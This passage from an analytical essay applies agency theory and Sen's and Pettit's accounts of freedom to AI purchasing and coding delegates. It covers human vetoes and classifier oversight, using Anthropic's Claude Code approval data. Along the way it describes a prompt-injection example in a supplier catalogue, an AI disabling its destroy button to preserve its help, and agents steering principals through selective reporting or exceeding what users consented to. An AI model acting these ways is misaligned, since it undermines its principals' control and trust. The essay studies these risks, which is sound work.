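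The agent may also act on something the principal never reads. In Darapaneni and colleagues' hypothetical case, an AI agent places forty overpriced orders because one supplier's catalogue page contains an instruction for any reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent correctly compares prices among the suppliers it believes it can use, so a log of its comparisons might look careful. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that users may believe they alone control an agent while others influence what it reads and aims for without the users noticing.

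Misunderstandings can build up when AI agents pass work to one another. If each handover loses a share ε of what the principal intended, Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that

*share lost after k handovers = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ*

If each handover loses 3 per cent, five handovers lose 14.1 per cent and ten lose 26.3 per cent. The 3 per cent is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that no agent corrects an earlier agent's mistake. One remedy is a rule that no agent may pass on more authority than it received. The rule limits the damage a misunderstanding can do, though it doesn't make misunderstandings less likely.

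Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that incentive pay is useless against slack of this kind, which leaves monitoring and built-in constraints.

### The case for keeping the theory

Economists can also keep the framework and change the agent's assumed preferences. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, modelled an AI adviser that may have more information than its user but can only send messages, while the user makes every decision. The adviser's preferences depend on its exchange with the user and the facts under discussion, but not on what the user then does or how it turns out. This differs from the usual models of delegation, where the agent cares which action the principal takes, and from contract theory, where the principal can pay the agent.

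In their example, a user chooses between two products. Product A is worth 0. Product B has two features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and it is worth 2 if both are good and −1 otherwise. Without advice, B is worth ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −¼ on average, so the user buys A.

The adviser knows both features but can mention only one, and it must tell the truth. Its designers reward it for seeming helpful, measured by how much the fact it mentions would improve the choice of a user who took that fact at face value. Mentioning a bad feature earns nothing, because the user would have bought A anyway. Mentioning a good one earns ½, because B then appears to be worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½. So the adviser mentions a good feature whenever there is one, and a rational user who hears about a good feature learns only that B's features aren't both bad. B is then worth ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0, so the advice has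 no value. If the adviser instead mentioned a bad feature whenever there was one, the user would buy B only when both features were good, and the advice would be worth ¼ × 2 = ½.

The adviser in this example knows everything about the product, never lies and leaves the decision to the user, yet the user gains nothing. A cleverer adviser with the same reward would do the same. By ordinary economic reasoning, the fault lies in the reward, and Immorlica and colleagues suggest that judging advice in hindsight, after the user has acted, might avoid the problem.

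Their model applies less easily to an AI that acts for itself. They suggest that if a firm lets an AI system reject job applicants, economists could still treat the rejections as a policy a person has approved, but that this may become less natural as people delegate more. The manufacturer's delegate places 1,000 orders a month, and the policy the manager has approved is to keep both plants supplied at the lowest total cost, which leaves the delegate to decide nearly everything.

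In a January 2026 position paper, Rauba and colleagues argued that researchers should treat systems of several AI agents as principal-agent problems. In such a system, a supervising AI divides a job among specialised agents and combines their answers. Each specialised agent sees material that the supervisor doesn't, and the supervisor can't read everything at once because it can take in only a limited amount of text.

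Rauba and colleagues answered several objections to applying agency theory to AI. They argued that the theory's assumption of rationality suits AI agents better than people, because developers train AI agents to optimise an objective, while people often fail to maximise anything. To the objection that better technology might let a supervisor see everything its agents do, they replied that there would be little reason to delegate if watching required no resources. They admitted that it is unclear what a "contract" with an AI would be, and suggested treating its public release as the moment of signing. What the AI conceals about itself before release would then count as hidden information, and what it does unobserved afterwards as hidden action.

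They say less about whether the remedies would work. They propose restricting the possible outcomes and rewarding the desired ones, but both require a designer who can recognise a bad outcome. An AI supervisor about as capable as its workers might recognise one. But the large gap in ability would then be between the supervisor and the human manager who relies on it.

### What survives a large gap in ability

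Aghion and Tirole's account of who decides still applies well, since the less a principal understands, the more often the agent's proposal determines the outcome. But her approval is safe only if the agent's favourite option is at least as good for her as doing nothing. Once a buyer has discovered the untested parts, his favourite option is far worse for her than doing nothing.

The upper limits on losses from hidden action do not hold for highly capable AI, because they require a complete list of the agent's actions. Balmaceda and colleagues' guarantee weakens as the list grows, and it does not apply if the agent has options nobody has listed.

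Holmström's informativeness principle still holds, but a more capable agent may leave the principal with fewer informative signals. A quick check of the freelance buyer's records cut his rent from 10 to 1.6, but only because the records usually looked worse when he hadn't searched. If he learns to produce equally convincing records without searching, the principal learns nothing about his effort from the check, and his rent returns to 10.

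Bergemann and colleagues point out that an AI can't fake an ability it lacks, and this is true however much cleverer the AI is than the examiner. But the examiner learns even less from a failed test if the AI is good at pretending to lack an ability.

Limits on what the agent may do hold up best, because the principal can set them without understanding the agent's reasons. If no order can exceed $5,000 and the agent can place only 1,000 orders a month, it can't spend more than $5 million a month, whatever it knows or wants. But a spending limit doesn't stop the agent from buying a cheap part that causes a recall, and it is only an assumption in the models that the agent can't get around the limits its principal sets.

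## Whether it is enough that the agent does what the principal wants

The four views disagree partly about facts, such as how much an agent can hide, and partly about what it means to hold power through someone else. Suppose the delegate buys everything just as the manager would have wished. Those who trust incentives would say the manager holds the delegate's power, because she gets the results she wanted. Those who locate power in the right to decide would also ask whether she could have got different results if she had wanted them. Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't settle this disagreement, because greater congruence made the principal happier with the agent's decisions but didn't let her make more of them herself.

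### Effective freedom and control

Economists usually judge a set of options by the best one in it. Sen (1987) pointed out in *Freedom of Choice* that, by this standard, a shopper is exactly as well off if every option disappears except the one she was going to choose. He objected that how much freedom she has is separate from how much it adds to her well-being. She may have lost nearly all of it and still buy the same thing. Similarly, a delegate that could buy only what the manager wants today would serve her as well today as one that could buy anything she asked for.

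Sen, however, thought that people could be free without making their own choices. In his Dewey Lectures, published in 1985 as *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, he distinguished effective freedom, which a person has when things turn out as she would choose, from freedom as control, which she has when she does the choosing herself. He also looked at people from the perspectives of well-being and agency, and held that neither could be reduced to the other.

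In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) quotes two of Sen's examples. In one, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because they know she would have refused it, although they think this lowers her chances of recovery. In the other, the police prevent street crime, which serves the liberty of people who don't want to be mugged. Neither the patient nor the people protected by the police control what happens, but Sen thought that they all had a kind of freedom that matters.

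Sen found the same kind of freedom in public policy. Between 1901 and 1960, life expectancy in England and Wales usually rose by one to four years a decade. It rose by six or seven in the decades that included the two world wars, which he attributed largely to the government's distribution of food and medical care. People became freer to live long lives, though hardly any of them had a say in the rationing.

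### Whether goodwill is enough

Pettit accepted that someone else may choose for a person, but he required that person's preference to be the reason for the result. Suppose local firms happen to be the cheapest this month. A delegate that responds only to price will buy locally, as its manager wants, but her wish has no effect on what it buys.

The preference must also be effective whatever it is. A prisoner who comes to like prison gets what he wants, but he would have stayed in prison even if he had wanted to leave. If that counted as freedom, people could free themselves by learning to want whatever they were going to get. Sen agreed with this condition.

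Pettit added a condition that Sen had not stated, that getting what one prefers must not depend on someone else's goodwill. In his example, an oil-rich ruler decides, perhaps on a whim, to provide his poor subjects with food, teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment in foreign hospitals. They can use these services or ignore them, so they get what they prefer either way, but he can withdraw the services whenever he likes. In a variation, they can secure their future by flattering him and his favourites. Pettit argued that if freedom could depend on favour, people could free themselves by learning to humour their masters, and that this is no more plausible than a prisoner freeing himself by learning to like his cell.

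Pettit's conditions don't require constant supervision. He thought people have "virtual" control over an arrangement if they leave it alone only because it gives them what they want, and would change it if it stopped doing so. He returned to the idea in a later chapter, *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*. The manager, who checks one order in ten, has this control over the other nine only if she would find out that they had stopped giving her what she wants. She might not find out with orders like 645, for the expensive hydraulic seals.

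According to Qizilbash's *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Pettit offered all this as a defence of Sen, but Sen took it as an objection. Sen replied with three situations involving a disabled woman. In the first, nobody helps her and she can't leave her house. In the second, volunteers always help her, and she goes out whenever she wants. In the third, she has well-paid servants who have to obey her. On Pettit's account, she is free to move around only in the third. Sen thought she was free to do so in the second as well, and that a theory of freedom should be able to distinguish going out with volunteers from being stuck at home.

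Sen conceded that his approach treats the volunteers and the servants alike, whereas Pettit's distinguishes them. He saw this as a reason to recognise several aspects of freedom. Qizilbash suggested that Sen's approach could distinguish them too if the woman's self-respect required her not to depend on volunteers, because self-respect is one of the things Sen wants people to be able to achieve.

An AI delegate may be more like the volunteers than the servants. Suppose it follows the manager's instructions because of how the vendor trained it, and the vendor can change that in the next update. This month she can direct $2 million of spending, and it would be odd to say that she has no more power than a manager without a delegate. Sen's answer seems right about this month. But Pettit's condition matters a great deal if she is deciding whether to lay off her human buyers, because she then needs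 to know what will keep the delegate obedient next year.

### Choosing agents who share one's aims

Principals who can't control an agent often look for one that shares their aims. Political scientists call this the ally principle. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* describes the standard model, in which a principal picks the agent whose aims are closest to hers. By the same reasoning, she should give more discretion to an agent with closer aims. In the earlier filter example, the less biased delegate accordingly got a higher cap.

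In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) examined which assumptions models of this kind depend on. Surprisingly, few results required anyone to dislike risk, but many required uncertainty to be fixed, so that every policy's outcome is equally predictable. Purchasing doesn't fit that assumption well, because an order from a familiar supplier is usually more predictable than one from a new one.

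The ally principle also has exceptions. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* found that it can fail when the principal delegates to an institution whose members want different things, as legislators do when they delegate to a government agency. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) showed that it can fail for small differences in bias when only a limited number of situations can arise. Suppose the manufacturer needs 0, 500 or 1,000 filters and the manager permits only those three orders. A delegate that would ideally order 100 too many and one that would ideally order 200 too many will both choose the right number every time, so the difference in their bias doesn't matter.

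An agent's superior knowledge can also outweigh a difference in aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that a principal who would hand an AI every possible decision must regard its values as almost perfectly aligned with hers. For a particular kind of decision, she can tolerate much more disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, the disagreement is about beliefs. The principal thinks there is an even chance of rain. The agent will forecast either 60 or 40 per cent, and she is certain that it will rain if the forecast is 60 and stay dry if it is 40. She will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding herself. But at a price of 0.9 the agent will always refuse, even when its forecast is 60 and she would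 accept if she knew that.

A principal who relies on shared aims takes a different risk if her own aims might change. Suppose the manager gives a delegate wide discretion because its purchases have matched her wishes for a year. She knows it bought what she wanted that year, but she may not know whether it would buy something else if she asked.

### Match rate and responsiveness rate

Suppose the manufacturer tries out two delegates, A and B, and each places 95 of 100 orders as the manager would have. She then decides to favour local firms, which calls for a different supplier on every one of the next 100 orders. A changes 90 of them as she wants, and B changes 20. Two simple measures describe their performance:

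*match rate = orders placed as she wants ÷ all orders*

*responsiveness rate = orders changed as she now wants ÷ orders her new priorities call for changing*

Before she changes her mind, both delegates have a match rate of 95 per cent, and she could watch thousands more orders without finding a difference. But A's responsiveness rate is 90 per cent and B's is 20 per cent. Their match rates also diverge once she changes her mind, though the gap can be small. If her new priorities had affected only 10 orders in 100, A would have changed 9 and B 2. Assuming that each still placed 95 per cent of the other 90 as she wanted, their match rates would be 94.5 and 87.5 per cent. B would look only slightly worse, even though it ignored eight of the ten changes she asked for.

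Judged by results alone, B was as useful as A for as long as the manager's priorities stayed the same, and the agency cost was the same too. But B's 95 good orders depended on her happening to want what B was going to buy anyway. By the condition that Sen and Pettit share, A gives her much more freedom than B does.

The match rate has another weakness when the delegate knows more than the manager, because what she would have ordered depends on what she knows. She would have bought the cheaper seals in order 645, so the delegate's choice lowers its match rate even if the delivery records justified it. It would be fairer to compare its orders with those she would have placed had she known everything it knows, but she can't calculate that. She can measure responsiveness with less information, because she can see whether orders have moved to local firms even if she can't tell which local firm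 is best.

Responsiveness can be misleading too. If A would have moved 15 of the 100 orders to local firms without being asked, because their prices had fallen, her instruction accounts for only 75 of the 90 changes. She could find this out by giving the new instruction for a random half of the orders and comparing the two halves. A single test covers only one change of mind. A delegate might switch to local firms when asked but keep buying from one favoured supplier after she tells it to stop, and Pettit's condition requires her preference to be effective in both cases. She also can't tell from a high rate whether the delegate will still respond after the vendor's next update.

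Cases are hardest when the agent has influenced what the principal wants. Qizilbash discusses Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whom Pettit uses as an example of someone who can do as she pleases only because her husband allows it. Nora's match rate would have been high for most of the play, but towards the end she tells her husband that he arranged everything to suit his own tastes, and that she came to share them or pretended to.

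The same thing could happen in purchasing. Suppose B ignores the instruction to buy locally, but its monthly reports emphasise local firms' late deliveries until the manager no longer wants to buy from them. Its match rate then returns to 95 per cent. Or suppose A's reports persuaded her to favour local firms in the first place. A then scores 90 per cent for responding to a wish it had produced. In both cases, the delegate could have influenced her without meaning to, simply by habitually reporting some facts and leaving out others.

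A change of mind that came from the delegate can still count. She employs it partly for what it knows, and if local firms really do deliver late, she is right to reconsider. The source of the change matters less than whether she would still have made it after seeing the facts that the reports left out. To measure the delegate's responsiveness separately from its influence on her, she could use only changes of priority that come from elsewhere, such as the company's board. To measure that influence, she could compare her priorities with those of a colleague who knows the business but doesn't read the reports.

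### Measuring power that includes an assistant's help

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham propose a measure that extends the idea of responsiveness from one change of mind to many. They define a goal as a set of outcomes that a person might want. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability *V* that she would reach it if she had it, given what the AI would actually do. They then combine these probabilities:

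*power in bits = log₂(sum of V² over all possible goals)*

Squaring gives more weight to goals that she can reach reliably. She has 1 bit of power if she can choose between two certain outcomes, but none if she can only choose between two coin tosses, with a different pair of outcomes for each.

Suppose the manager might have any of eight priorities for the next order, each of which calls for a different supplier. Delegates A and B would each follow her current priority with probability 0.95. If she had any one of the other seven instead, A would follow it with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2.

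| | Sum of *V*² | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect delegate** | 8 | 3 |
| **Delegate A** | 0.95² + 7 × 0.9² = 6.57 | 2.7 |
| **Delegate B** | 0.95² + 7 × 0.2² = 1.18 | 0.2 |

A in effect lets her choose with certainty among six or seven suppliers, while B lets her choose among only slightly more than one.

Heitzig and Potham propose an AI designed to increase human power without knowing or guessing what the person wants. They trained a simulated robot to do this in a small grid where a locked door blocked a human's way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside, without learning where the human wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham say that tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings are still needed.

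An assistant's help therefore counts as part of the human's power, whether or not she could compel the assistant to give it. A later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, is inspired by Sen's work on capabilities. Under the measure, as in Sen's view, the disabled woman has as much power with volunteers as with equally reliable servants.

Suppose a human has more power with an AI's help than without it, and the AI can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. *A Fair Objective* shows that for most settings of its model, an AI that tries to increase human power will disable the destroy button, because pressing it would end the AI's help for good. The AI will usually leave the pause button working unless it expects the human to use either button too often or its help makes too much difference. Pettit's ruler would be acting similarly if he refused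 to step down because his subjects had come to depend on his hospitals. Someone who thinks that power lies in the right to decide would say that the human has lost the most important part of her power, even though her measured power has gone up.

Other features of the proposal are closer to Pettit's position. In the 2025 version, the AI assumes that people plan for the worst action it hasn't ruled out. If it might not carry out a request, they can't rely on it when they plan, and they reach fewer of their goals. The AI can therefore increase their power by binding itself in advance to respond to certain commands in certain ways.

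The AI also has a reason to check that a command isn't a mistake. In the later paper's simple model, suppose the human gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of getting what she wants by 1 per cent. If the AI obeys her first command, the probability that she gets what she wants, adjusted for delay, is 0.891. If it waits for her to confirm once, and starts again when her two answers differ, the figure rises to 0.964. Requiring a second confirmation lowers it to 0.958. So the AI that gives the human the most power does not act instantly on every command.

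An older measure, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv called "empowerment", is how much a person's actions can influence the state of the world. It takes no account of her goals or her mistakes, so it would not lead an AI to ask for confirmation. An assistant that maximised it would offer her as many options as possible, while Heitzig and Potham's assistant would offer fewer because people choose badly from very long menus.

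Their measure does not rule out manipulation. They acknowledge that the AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if true beliefs would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. They suggest penalising the AI for the difference between what people believe about each other and what the AI believes about them. That would discourage this deception, but it wouldn't stop the AI from influencing which goals people adopt. The measure covers every goal a person might have, so her measured power can stay the same while the AI steers her towards one of them.

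Heitzig and Potham also see a middle ground between an AI that keeps every option open and one that only tries to satisfy its user. The AI could form beliefs about its user's goals and give more weight to the likelier ones. If it put all the weight on the manager's current priority, A and B would again score the same.

Designers could reduce people's dependence on the AI by making it assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even try to minimise human power. This would give it a reason to preserve what people can do without it.

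## Whether people use the veto they keep

Suppose the manufacturer's bank releases no payment until the manager approves it, and she refuses 10 of the month's 1,000 orders. The delegate may be nearly faultless, proposing only ten bad orders, all of which she catches. Or it may propose 100 bad orders, of which she catches ten and signs the other 90. Leaving aside any good orders she refuses by mistake,

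*refusal rate = share of orders that are bad × share of bad orders she catches*

She refuses 1 per cent of orders in both cases (1% × 100% in the first, 10% × 10% in the second). No one can tell from her approval record which case is hers, but her power over the delegate depends on it. If she signs without looking, she lacks even Pettit's "virtual" control, because she won't notice when the delegate stops giving her what she wants. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal also approves nearly everything, but she has thought about it and has no better option.

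### Congress and the agencies it rarely overrules

Political scientists met the same problem in the US Congress, which delegates much of its work to regulatory agencies and seldom overrules them. Many political scientists accepted what Postell (2019), in *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation*, calls the abdication hypothesis. It holds that members of Congress care more about re-election than about policy, so they take credit for a law's popular aims and leave the unpopular details to unelected officials. Oversight hearings were rare, Congress gave little attention to agencies' budgets and appointments, and members often knew little about what the agencies did.

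Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control*, tested this view against its opposite using the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising and unfair competition. In a shorter article on the same research, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, they pointed out that a Congress in full control would also hold few hearings. Its committees could reward obedient agencies with money, influence appointments, and have their staff monitor the work informally. They could save hearings and investigations for agencies that misbehaved. The better this "club behind the door" works, the less often Congress has to use it, so rare hearings fit both theories.

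To tell the theories apart, Weingast and Moran looked at how the FTC's actions changed when its overseers' preferences changed. The responsiveness rate is based on the same idea. They measured the preferences of the senators on the FTC's oversight subcommittee with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. The ratings alone predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a new consumer lending law, and a smaller share under older laws on textile labels and the protection of small businesses, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher.

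In 1979 Congress attacked the FTC as a runaway agency, and over the next two years it halted the most controversial investigations. Weingast and Moran argued that the overseers had changed rather than the agency. After the 1976 election, only two of the six members of the Senate oversight subcommittee had served on it before. The subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC was still pursuing many cases that the previous members had encouraged.

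This is good evidence that a principal can have influence without intervening much, but it concerns only one agency, and public enthusiasm for consumer protection could have influenced both the senators and the commissioners. In *The congressional-bureaucratic system*, Weingast (1984) acknowledged that he had argued "an extreme view" and left open whether a milder hypothesis of shared influence was more accurate. *The Congressional Competition for Control of Delegated Power* objects to treating Congress as one principal, because committee members compete with each other for control of agencies and sometimes defy the majority. An agency might therefore respond closely to a few senators while Congress as a whole has little control over it.

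### How often users refuse a coding agent

Coding agents provide better data because the software can record every approval. Anthropic's Claude Code writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked permission before running a command or changing a file, which gave the user a veto over most of the important steps.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. It described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. That August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave the figure as 97 per cent. The two figures may not count the same requests in the same way, so the rise may not be real.

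Many users had given up the veto. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 per cent. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval each time, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

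None of this proves that users were careless. Most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic accepts, and a careful user with a reliable agent would approve nearly all of them. Users were also much more selective when Claude Code presented a plan for approval, rejecting 39 per cent of plans. A plan covers a whole piece of work, and the user is likely to have an opinion about it. But users can reject a plan just to ask for a different one, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how many faults they caught.

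### A test with planted commands

The refusal rate is hard to interpret because it depends on both how many proposals are bad and how many of those the overseer catches, and neither is known. An experimenter can remove the first unknown by planting a bad proposal. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research firm. They worked in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Because every planted command was bad, the share that testers refused was also the share they caught.

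They caught 143, or 13.6 per cent. An automated classifier, an AI model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The published figures imply the following split:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. A firm that used both would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, compared with 89.0 per cent with the classifier alone, so the human veto would have added almost nothing.

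The result also helps interpret the 97 per cent approval rate. If ordinary users caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and refused nothing else, a refusal rate of 3 per cent would mean that 22 per cent of all commands were dangerous, which is hard to believe. Either ordinary users are more careful than the testers were or, more likely, most of their refusals have nothing to do with danger.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who approve everything without reading it probably get through more requests, which could account for some of the drop.

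Anthropic ran the test to justify a change to its product, which is one reason to treat the comparison with care. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. People protecting their own company's database might look harder, although knowing about the evaluation should have made the testers more careful. The headline comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. In March, Anthropic had reported that the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of a small set of real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It said then that someone who carefully reviewed every action would arguably be worse off with the classifier.

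Even allowing for these doubts, the testers did too badly for the ordinary veto to be reliable. If people caught dangerous commands in their own work four times as often as the testers did, they would still miss almost half.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of the sessions that used the classifier. This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose which mode to work in and an AI model graded the harm.

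### Moving the veto to a classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for manual approval. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 per cent of chats that use it are interrupted at least once.

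The change may well prevent more harm, but it moves the veto from the person to the software. The user can switch back to manual approval or add her own rules. If she accepts the defaults, the classifier blocks actions according to the vendor's rules.

Congress also uses rules to control agencies that it doesn't have time to watch. Postell describes an argument by the political scientists McCubbins, Noll and Weingast that procedures can provide much of this control. If an agency has to announce a proposed rule and take comments on it seriously, the groups that Congress wanted to protect can defend themselves, so members don't need to follow every decision. But Congress writes those procedures. A manufacturer that wrote its own rules for a purchasing classifier, such as a ban on contracts longer than a year, would have a good claim that the resulting refusals were its own. It would have a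 weaker claim if the classifier used the vendor's default rules.

Even a rule that the principal writes leaves something for the classifier to decide. Anthropic found that when its classifier let dangerous actions through, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the record of earlier versions. Similarly, a classifier reviewing the delegate's orders would have to infer what the manager meant by her instructions.

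### Faults that a careful person can miss

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a tester who read one properly should have refused it. Other faults are hard to see even when someone is looking for them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the permitted margin of error, and the scientists initially thought the agent had succeeded. They found the mistake only when they reviewed how it had produced the results.

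A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell that anything is wrong. Passi and Singh argue that to intervene usefully, people need to understand what the agent can do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. In the systems they observed, the builders mostly provided ways to intervene and did much less to help people understand. But more information doesn't always help. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating AI agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour, which is as long as the manufacturer's manager spends on each order she checks.

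A well-chosen signal can save some of this effort. In another task, the agent had to work out when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The project's lead researcher first looked at a simple graph of the front legs' positions. The left and right legs should move alternately, so if they didn't, something had already gone wrong. But the graph could still look right when every label was off by one video frame. This error can happen when data passes between two programming languages that number their entries differently.

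Passi and Singh did not measure how often people use a veto, and the scientists they followed were looking for faults, while most users are not. Their cases do show why paying attention is sometimes not enough. Principals are also limited in how much expert checking they can get.

### Losing the ability to oversee

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice but must still step in when something unusual happens and the job is hardest. A purchasing manager who spends two years approving the delegate's orders may slowly lose her sense of what a good price is, and a new manager who has only ever approved orders may never develop that sense.

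They also describe how training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. A tired overseer is more likely to approve a confident summary or a plan that is easy to skim, so training could produce more of both. The next overseer then has less reason to look closely. This can happen if training rewards approval rather than good work, even without any intent to deceive.

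The evidence that users lose skill is weaker than the evidence that they lose attention. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment for their position paper, relying instead on older automation research, users' self-reports, and early studies of AI use, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Anthropic's test measured attention within a single session, so it can't show whether anyone's judgment declines over months. Critics expect people to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people using an agent have to authorise actions, often several steps into a plan.

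A purchasing department could easily adopt some of their proposed remedies. The manager could write down which supplier she would choose before she sees the delegate's choice, or place some orders without the delegate each month to stay in practice. The firm could also plant errors in the delegate's proposals and see how many she catches. If she refuses 1 per cent of real orders but catches only 2 of 20 planted errors, the delegate's real error rate is probably nearer 10 per cent than 1. If she catches all 20, it is probably close to 1 per cent.

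This works only if the planted errors are about as hard for her to spot as the real ones. The firm could easily plant an order like 212, which has one quote instead of five. It would struggle to plant one like 645, the expensive hydraulic seals, because nobody at the firm can say for certain whether that order was a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge their staff.

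### Supervising by exception

Defenders of the human veto can reply that approving each step is how beginners supervise. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, where a turn lasts from when it starts working until it stops. Someone who approves every action seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic concluded that experienced users were supervising differently and hadn't necessarily given up oversight.

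Some evidence from outside coding supports this. Anthropic (2026) gave outside researchers access to summaries of how people used Claude in April and May. A Stanford University group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced before using it. But rewriting a draft is easier than stopping an agent that has already begun to act.

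The rise in interruptions is also smaller than the rise in automatic approval, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes it as slight. Users interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information in 32 per cent of cases. In another 17 per cent they found it slow, stuck or excessive, and some users already had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude in about 3 turns out of 100. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway. The figures are consistent with supervision by exception, but they don't show that users step in at the right moments.

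Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than users interrupt it. This may help a user who isn't watching closely, but it means that the agent often determines when she gets to make a decision.

A veto that the principal rarely uses can still restrain an agent that expects her to use it. Weingast and Moran's "club behind the door", the threat of sanctions, worked because agencies wanted money and feared public investigation. A coding agent doesn't obviously lose anything when a user interrupts it, so the threat of interruption may have little effect on how it behaves otherwise. Training could make an agent behave as though the user were always watching, but then the restraint would come mainly from the vendor.

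Supervision by exception also depends on people noticing faults. Software suits it unusually well, as Anthropic points out, because people can run and test a program before they release it. Some purchasing faults are just as easy to notice. If a missing part stopped a production line, the manager would hear about it within hours, whether or not she had read the order. Nothing similar would alert her to the problem with order 212, because the bearings arrived on time.

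## Whether a less capable principal can check the work

Even a manager who gives every order her full attention must be able to tell a bad order from a good one, and her attention costs money. When checking costs more than it saves, a sensible manager leaves the delegate's choices alone, good or bad, so the cost of monitoring is also a measure of her control.

### How much slack a rational principal leaves alone

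Let *p* be the share of orders that are faulty, *L* the cost of a fault, *c* the cost of a check, and *d* the probability that a check catches a fault. A check saves *L* only if the order is faulty and the manager notices, so on average it saves *pdL*. It pays only if this is more than *c*, which means

*p > c/(dL)*

Suppose the delegate also buys hand tools. A check costs $3 and a faulty order costs $50. If the manager catches 90 per cent of faults, checking pays only when more than 3/(0.9 × 50) = 6.7 per cent of orders are faulty. If the orders are harder to judge and she catches only half the faults with the same effort, the threshold rises to 12 per cent, so the delegate can get almost twice as many orders wrong before checking is worth the cost. If she caught fewer than 6 per cent of faults, checking wouldn't pay even if every order were faulty.

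The average loss from faults can reach *c*/*d* per order before she starts checking, which is $3.33 when she catches 90 per cent of faults and $6 when she catches half. This limit doesn't depend on the cost of a fault, because she starts checking at a lower fault rate when faults cost more.

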